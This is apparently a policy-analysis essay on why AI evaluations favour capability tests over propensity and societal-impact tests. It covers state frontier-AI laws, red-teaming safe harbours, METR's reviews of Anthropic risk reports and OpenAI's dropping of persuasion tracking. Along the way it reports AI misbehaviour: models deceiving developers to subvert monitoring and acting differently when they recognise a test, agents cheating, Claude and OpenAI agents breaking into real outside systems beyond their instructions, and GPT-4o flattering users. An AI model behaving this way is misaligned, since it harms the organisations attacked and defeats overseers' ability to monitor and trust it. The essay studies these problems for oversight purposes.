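*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They have to manage "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a model that escapes control. Help with weapons depends mainly on capability, while the other two also depend on what the model tends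 to do.

Each company's central duty is to publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them and which safeguards follow. The law doesn't require a similar threshold for behaviour, such as a rate of deception that would delay a release. The framework also has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess these risks, but a company that uses them very little can comply by saying so.

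Two other duties concern propensity. The company's framework must address risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company must send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

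That definition excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so finding deception in such a test doesn't by itself create an incident that the company must report. This removes a reason to avoid testing for it. The company would still have to summarise the result if the test was part of its catastrophic risk assessment for a new model.

These duties do not cover societal impact in the sense of bias, privacy, energy use or labour. A biased model could disadvantage a million job applicants without approaching the threshold of 50 serious injuries in one incident. In one of its findings, the legislature also moves from impacts to capabilities, starting with companies' research on "their technologies' impacts" and concluding that the public would benefit from more information about "frontier AI capabilities".

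New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as using the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds, so the duties in New York's law should divide between the three kinds of evaluation in much the same way. The clearest difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

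Illinois added an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer then publishes a redacted version of the report.

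These rules address some of the problems that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The audit also only checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. An auditor could confirm that a company tested for every capability on its list and never check whether the model cheats.

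The bill protects employees who tell state or federal authorities, or certain people within the company, about a serious danger. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so the bill may not protect a researcher for what he told METR.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is broader. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and must consider whether their model poses other systemic risks to public health, fundamental rights or society. They must treat a model's propensities, as well as its capabilities, as sources of risk. Developers also have to document energy use for regulators. Much of this information never reaches the public, because signatories send full reports to the EU's AI Office and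 publish summaries only if doing so helps to manage a systemic risk.

The state laws therefore codify much of the tilt toward capability testing. They require routine work on capability thresholds, cover model behaviour mainly when it could lead to catastrophe, and leave out the subjects on which developers publish least. The EU code corrects more of the tilt, though more for regulators than for customers. A company with limited staff will do the compulsory work first, and it could comply with all three state laws while publishing nothing about bias. Legislators may still have good reasons to leave discrimination and privacy to other laws.

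The approaching deadlines seem to have prompted companies to act. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which ranks developers on safety, reports that five of them published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines neared. It also describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

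### Protection for people who test in good faith

Many useful evaluators are academics, journalists and hobbyists who have no contract with a developer and use the public version of a model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that terms of service written to stop abuse also forbid much of what these testers do, such as trying to get around a safeguard. A tester who reports a fault may lose their account or face a legal threat. Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules, or suspend their accounts.

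Some companies already give selected researchers special access, but they can favour those they like. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues propose programmes open to a wider range of testers and faults, and a standard form for reporting the faults. They also propose a central body to pass reports to every developer whose model may share the fault, since a trick that makes one chatbot reveal private data may well work on others.

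Such protection would probably reduce the tilt a little, because tests of privacy, harmful content or hijacking often require the tester to provoke the model into doing something the terms forbid, while maths benchmarks don't. Under the EU code's version of this protection, signatories promise not to retaliate against the outside evaluators to whom they give access, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Signatories also can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

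### Shielding results from lawsuits

A law could also protect the company, rather than the tester, by stopping plaintiffs from using the company's own test results against it. In the invented example of a developer choosing between two tests, a complete shield would remove the propensity test's 30% risk of losing 8 in court. If the company kept any fault private, the remaining 70% chance of gaining 2 would make the test worth $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$. The company would then be willing to run it, but would still prefer the capability test, worth 8, and would have an incentive to conceal a bad result.

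A shield that applied only to published results would work differently. Suppose that publishing the fault costs the company 3 in lost reputation, and that a court obtains a hidden finding with probability $q$. Publishing costs less than hiding when

$$3 < 8q,$$

which means when $q$ is above 37.5%. If the company expects to publish whatever it finds, the test is worth $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 3 = 0.5$, so it is still worth running. The shield encourages openness only if the company believes that a hidden result is fairly likely to come out. Subpoenas and whistleblowers would have to supply that threat.

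Environmental law offers some evidence about how companies respond. Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that firms reported under this policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Firms may have had few serious violations to report, but the result is also consistent with firms disclosing minor violations and concealing serious ones.

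In California and Illinois, AI companies submit incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to the state, but both legislatures exempted these documents from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised totals of incidents each year from 2027. The exemptions make it safer for a company to tell officials about problems with its model, but customers learn only that an incident occurred, not whose model was involved.

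## Telling considered priorities from pressure

Premise 4 is harder to test than the others, because an evaluator with nothing to gain from the results might also test capability first. There are at least four good reasons to do so, but they justify some kinds of neglect much better than others.

### Reasons to test capability first

A model that can't do something harmful won't do it, however willing it is. Let $c$ be the chance that a model is able to cause a particular catastrophe, $w$ the chance that an able model would try, and $f$ the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is then

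$$R = c \times w \times f.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $c$ is 1% and $f$ is 50%. The risk can't exceed 0.5% whatever $w$ is, so studying the model's willingness could hardly change a decision. If $c$ rises to 60%, the risk could be anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on $w$, so $w$ becomes well worth measuring. The same reasoning explains why evaluators worried about misuse start with capability. A criminal supplies the willingness, so evaluators mainly need to know $c$ and $f$.

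This reason applies only to harms that require rare skill. Any chatbot can flatter its users, and any agent allowed to delete files can delete the wrong one, so a developer can't justify delaying tests for flattery by saying its model isn't yet capable of it.

The second reason is that capability tests have clearer right answers. As *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* points out, someone testing a capability usually only needs to know whether the model completed the task. Someone testing a propensity often has to examine how the model did it, and must first decide what counts as, say, cheating rather than resourcefulness. Two careful testers can decide this differently and report different rates of cheating for the same model.

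Propensity results also generalise poorly across situations. An agent's rate of cheating can triple when it sees a teammate get away with it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also warns that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case even a sound result for one model would be weak evidence about the next.

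But unreliable results are a reason to run fewer routine propensity tests, not to do less research on better ones. If a good method takes three years to develop and the dangerous ability is two years away, the research should have started a year ago. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* made this argument in early 2024, when its contributors thought dangerous abilities might arrive that year. In September 2026, Cotra wrote that there was still no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. By then, models were breaking into real companies. Testing capability first was sensible in 2023, but someone planning ahead would have worked harder on the methods needed next.

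The last reason for omitting effects on society is that many appear only after release. Nobody can measure in advance how a model will change the job market, so leaving this out of a launch-day system card isn't evidence of commercial or political pressure. But this doesn't explain why developers omit the electricity used in training, which they could calculate before release, or why they publish so little after release, when they have records of how millions of people use the product.

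### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

An outside review of Anthropic's report relied heavily on the first of these reasons. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's claim that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer doesn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and in its training of the models to behave well.

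They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

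Judging by its table of contents, the core of Anthropic's argument gives about nine pages to whether the models have strong covert capabilities and about 17 to whether they are misaligned. The METR reviewers still relied mainly on limits on the models' capabilities, because the evidence about behaviour wasn't good enough. So a decision can rest mainly on capability for a considered reason, even when the developer has written more about behaviour.

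The reviewers' reason will stop applying as models improve, and METR's own work over the previous year suggests this is already happening. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic partly because Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had limited abilities. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence that becomes available only after the risk has been taken.

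In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk from its models automating research and development. METR accepted the conclusion because later evidence had shown that the model wasn't capable enough to do this, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

By June it was also becoming harder to show what a model couldn't do. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly, and failed to find one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in open-ended research, and Anthropic had shared a little further evidence. But METR was judging from a trend, since the model hadn't failed a test that showed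 this limit. Anthropic has the same difficulty. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too near the top for the tests to reveal a limit.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

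The reason for prioritizing capability tests mostly no longer applies to hacking. Models can take over simulated company networks, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. Whether a model will attack systems it was told to leave alone is now at least as important as whether it can. Outside evaluations before release don't yet fully reflect this. In September METR (2026) spent 10 business days testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks to learn whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The summary states that it doesn't try to assess the model's alignment. Focusing on capability may have been a sensible use of 10 days, but it left Anthropic and other testers to assess the model's behaviour.

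Anthropic turned to studying behaviour after its own models had broken into outside systems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three break-ins, then a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests from the same outside partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

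The search began only after real organisations had been affected. That timing fits an evaluator following considered priorities, who would have started looking harder at behaviour once the ability was there, but it also fits a company reacting to embarrassment.

### What each explanation predicts

Some other observations separate the explanations better, because they predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction |
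|---|---|
| Good methods are lacking | Reporting improves as methods do, and doesn't fall where a method already works |
| Profit | Companies report less than developers that have nothing to sell |
| Reputation | Developers test for faults that the public would notice anyway, and avoid those that only they could reveal |
| Considered priorities | Developers give extra attention to what only they can measure, if it is cheap and useful to know |

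The first prediction does well for propensity. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* listed what developers were reporting in early 2024. GPT-4 had been tested for harmful output, made-up facts, bias and refusals, and Claude 3 for harmlessness, refusals and honesty, though the paper said the honesty tests probably measured mainly whether the model's statements were true. Testers have since learned to use one language model to run another through hundreds of scenarios and grade the results, and OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra contains 22 propensity tests. This growth fits the idea that developers had been waiting for workable methods, but customers began buying agents and complaining about them in the same two years, which could also explain it.

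On societal impact, Reuel and colleagues blame thin reporting on privacy and data labour on a lack of methods, but that can't explain all of the labour gap. Counting the people who labelled a model's data and stating what they earned takes only bookkeeping.

 Counting the people who labelled a model's data and stating what they earned takes bookkeeping, not a new science.

### Energy figures for Gemma but not for Gemini

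Environmental reporting is the main evidence that a lack of methods is not the explanation, because developers did more of it in 2022 than they did later. Scores for individual companies help show why. Anyone can download Google's Gemma models, but not its larger Gemini models. On the scale from 0 to 3, the release reports for Gemma 1, 2 and 3 scored 2, 2 and 1 for environmental impact, while those for Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, published over roughly the same period, all scored 0.

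Google plainly knew how to produce the figures. Its scores for financial cost follow the same pattern, with 1 for each of those Gemma releases and 0 for each Gemini release. Since naming the chips and the running time was enough for a 1, Google apparently left out even that for its most valuable models. (A later Gemma 1.1 release also scored zero on both.)

An evaluator might withhold the chips and hours used to train its larger models because it is embarrassed about their energy use, which was presumably much higher. It could also be protecting a trade secret, since a rival could use those figures to estimate how much computing went into a model. Secrecy is a more respectable motive than embarrassment, but it is still commercial. Considered priorities leave out the evaluator's own losses from publishing, including losses to competitors.

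Meta's record does not fit a general decline. It received the maximum score for environmental impact on six of the seven releases that Reuel and colleagues show, including Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta let people download all of those models, so it had less to hide about how it had built them. Part of the industry's decline may therefore come from a shift toward closed models.

Some figures are missing because they are hard to obtain. A non-profit developer told the interviewers that some companies that rent out computers won't even reveal a data centre's zip code, and without a location a developer can't work out the emissions from its electricity use. This is a real obstacle for a small organisation, but a company that owns its data centres knows where they are, so it has little excuse for not reporting these emissions.

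### Companies and non-profits

If profit were the main cause, companies should report less on social impact than developers with nothing to sell. The table gives average scores by type of developer. The last column averages the six dimensions other than environmental impact.

| Developer | All seven | Environmental impact | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| Non-profits | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
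| Companies | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Government-affiliated | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Overall, companies and non-profits scored about the same, and government-affiliated developers scored lowest. A simple profit explanation doesn't fit these results, or those on the dimensions that critics of the industry discuss most, because companies scored higher than non-profits on bias (0.74 to 0.50) and sensitive content (0.95 to 0.50).

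The comparison is weak, though, because there are so few developers outside industry. Allowing for rounding, every academic average is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests the group contains only eight releases. Four fully detailed entries out of 56 would account for nearly all of academia's lead over companies. The same arithmetic suggests about 12 releases from non-profits and 11 from government-affiliated developers.

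One interviewee at a company suggested that non-profits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources. If a small non-profit and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars report equally little evaluation, the company is probably giving it a much smaller share of what it could afford, so equal scores can reflect quite different priorities.

Environmental impact is the exception, and the profit explanation is strongest there. Non-profits scored more than twice as high as companies, and in the regression the odds of a better score were roughly four to five times higher for academic and non-profit developers. Their lack of money can't explain their higher scores. They had less to lose by revealing how much computing they used, as Meta did with its downloadable models.

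### Faults the public would notice

Fear for its reputation could make a company test more or test less, so it can explain almost any result unless the prediction is narrower: companies test more for faults that would become public anyway and less for faults that would otherwise stay hidden. Sensitive content, the best-covered dimension, fits this prediction. So do energy use and data labour, which are covered less and which only the developer can measure.

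However, sensitive content is also easier to measure, so convenience as well as fear is a reason to test for it. One interviewee at a company said that sensitive content is easier to define and test for once the cultural background is fixed, and that awareness of the problem had brought more data and better metrics.

The decline in reporting on bias helps a little to separate political pressure from a lack of methods as explanations. Researchers have had bias benchmarks for years, yet developers report less about bias than they did in 2022. We would expect that decline from political pressure but not from a lack of methods, and one designer at an American company told the interviewers that political pressure was the reason. Another interviewee said instead that bias depends so much on context that no test exists for some kinds, though that could explain low reporting better than a decline.

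The pattern across dimensions is also hard to explain by considered priorities. If developers thought only about the value of the information, they would put some extra effort into reporting what no outsider could, particularly when the figures should already be in their accounts, as with training energy and labellers' pay. Instead, they put less effort into it. Publishing a few lines about chips and hours would take almost nothing away from work on catastrophic risk, so developers could do it even if they believe, as many safety researchers would, that these figures matter less than that risk.

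Concern for reputation does not explain Anthropic's August report well. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several awkward disclosures in it: grading pressure on the models' written reasoning, direct training on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and agents that had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic also revealed a gap in its screening for chemical and biological weapons that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering most of this. A company might publish it to earn trust, but then reputation is again being used to explain the opposite of what it was supposed to predict.

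### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

One decision is easier to examine because OpenAI gave its reasons in writing. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, acting autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI couldn't release a model that still rated "high" in any of them after safeguards.

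In August 2024, persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o was rated above "low", and it was barely above. OpenAI later had its models write replies to people on a Reddit forum who had asked others to change their minds, and placed several models around the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers. Under the framework, a "high" rating meant being more persuasive than nearly everyone.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks. It said that a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that it would address it through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political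 campaigning, and investigations of covert influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

These are serious reasons. A propaganda campaign usually works slowly, and other people can counter it, while nobody can recall a released virus. A company can also learn more about influence operations from its usage records than from a test on volunteers.

Critics quoted by Fortune disagreed. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake to downgrade the risk of persuasion while models were growing more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, objected that persuasion can be gravely dangerous for particular people, such as children, even if it isn't a catastrophe for society.

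The new framework gives some reason for suspicion. OpenAI published the criteria and the decision together, so we can't tell from the criteria whether it would have dropped any category that failed them. It also created a second list for risks that didn't yet meet the criteria but deserved research, including long-range autonomy and a model's hiding of its abilities. OpenAI could have put persuasion on that list but didn't. The same document allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so it was clearly thinking about competition.

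Ten days later OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. In its account of the mistake, OpenAI admitted that none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. Tracking persuasion wouldn't necessarily have caught this, because the old tests measured how well a model could change minds, not how readily it agreed with people. But the episode showed that a model's influence on users could be a serious problem without meeting OpenAI's definition of a severe one.

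OpenAI did some of the replacement work. It kept publishing reports on influence operations, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests. It also signed the EU code of practice, which requires an assessment of harmful manipulation. But persuasion didn't return to the main capability tests, which in OpenAI's November 2026 card covered biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

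Researchers at UK AISI and Oxford found that AI could out-persuade elite debaters. Under the 2023 wording, that might have been enough to rate a model "high" and block its release. Anthropic still tests how well a model can run a covert influence campaign, so the subject can't be too difficult to measure.

The case doesn't fit the critics' argument neatly, because OpenAI dropped a capability test. If companies kept such tests for their publicity value, OpenAI should have welcomed a finding that its model was more persuasive than nearly everyone. The case better fits the idea that companies dislike any test, of capability or otherwise, that can stop a product or cause political trouble, and a persuasion test could do both. But an evaluator worried mainly about mass deaths could have made the same choice without thinking about sales.

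### Has anyone published an allocation?

The most direct evidence of considered priorities would be a published explanation from a developer or institute of how it divides its effort among capability, propensity and societal impact. None appears to have published one. OpenAI's framework gives criteria for choosing among dangerous abilities, but not for choosing between a hacking test and a study of flattery or job losses. Anthropic's risk report describes its threat models in detail but doesn't explain why each kind of test received the amount of work it did. When the British government removed bias from AISI's remit, it didn't say how the institute should divide its effort among the remaining subjects.

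METR's risk report for February and March 2026, summarised in METR (2026), gives about 11 pages to what AI agents can do and 12 to whether they would attempt harmful actions. The second part charts real incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it was. The two parts are nearly equal in length because an agent has to be both able and inclined to cause the harm the report examines. The report does not cover societal impact, so the split gives no guidance on it.

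A published allocation can be simple. An institute could list its staff and spending for each kind of evaluation, name the decisions each kind could change, and say what would make it move people from one kind to another. Outsiders would disagree with the result, but they could point to the specific choices they object to.

### When a good reason is also convenient

A company's stated reason for a decision is poor evidence of what caused it, because a company under commercial pressure can usually find a good reason too. Suppose a company following considered priorities always gives a sound reason, and a company bending to pressure gives one nine times out of ten. If the two seem equally likely at first, hearing a sound reason raises the probability of considered priorities from 50% to only $1/(1+0.9)$, or about 53%.

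Evaluation can tilt toward capability testing without anyone lying. Reasonable people can defend many different mixes of evaluation. If managers tend to approve the defensible proposals that also help sales, each decision will have a good justification, but the overall mix will still favor sales. Staff who sincerely believe in capability testing may also get promoted more often than those who believe in studying job losses. Interviews with these staff would reveal their sincere beliefs, but not how commercial pressure affected who was promoted.

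It is more useful to see what a developer does when its stated reason and its interests favor different choices. A developer that says it needn't test willingness until its model is capable enough could name the level of ability at which it will start. The stated reason probably influenced its decision if the tests begin when the model reaches that level, even if they delay a launch, and probably didn't if the developer raises the level instead. OpenAI could similarly say what result would lead it to put persuasion back on its list.

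A change in the law could also help distinguish priorities from pressure. A safe harbour for companies that publish unfavourable findings would reduce their legal risk without changing the value of those findings to the public. If a company had chosen its tests according to considered priorities, its choices should stay roughly the same after such a law. If it suddenly ran more tests of bias or deception, and no better method had arrived at the same time, that would suggest fear of lawsuits had been holding it back.

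The evidence on energy use may already exist, because developers that signed the EU code have to document their energy use for regulators. Regulators could compare those files with the companies' system cards. If a figure appears in the file but not in the card, the company didn't omit it for lack of a way to measure it. To find out why the company left it out, regulators would need internal messages from when it wrote the card, like those that courts obtained from Meta.
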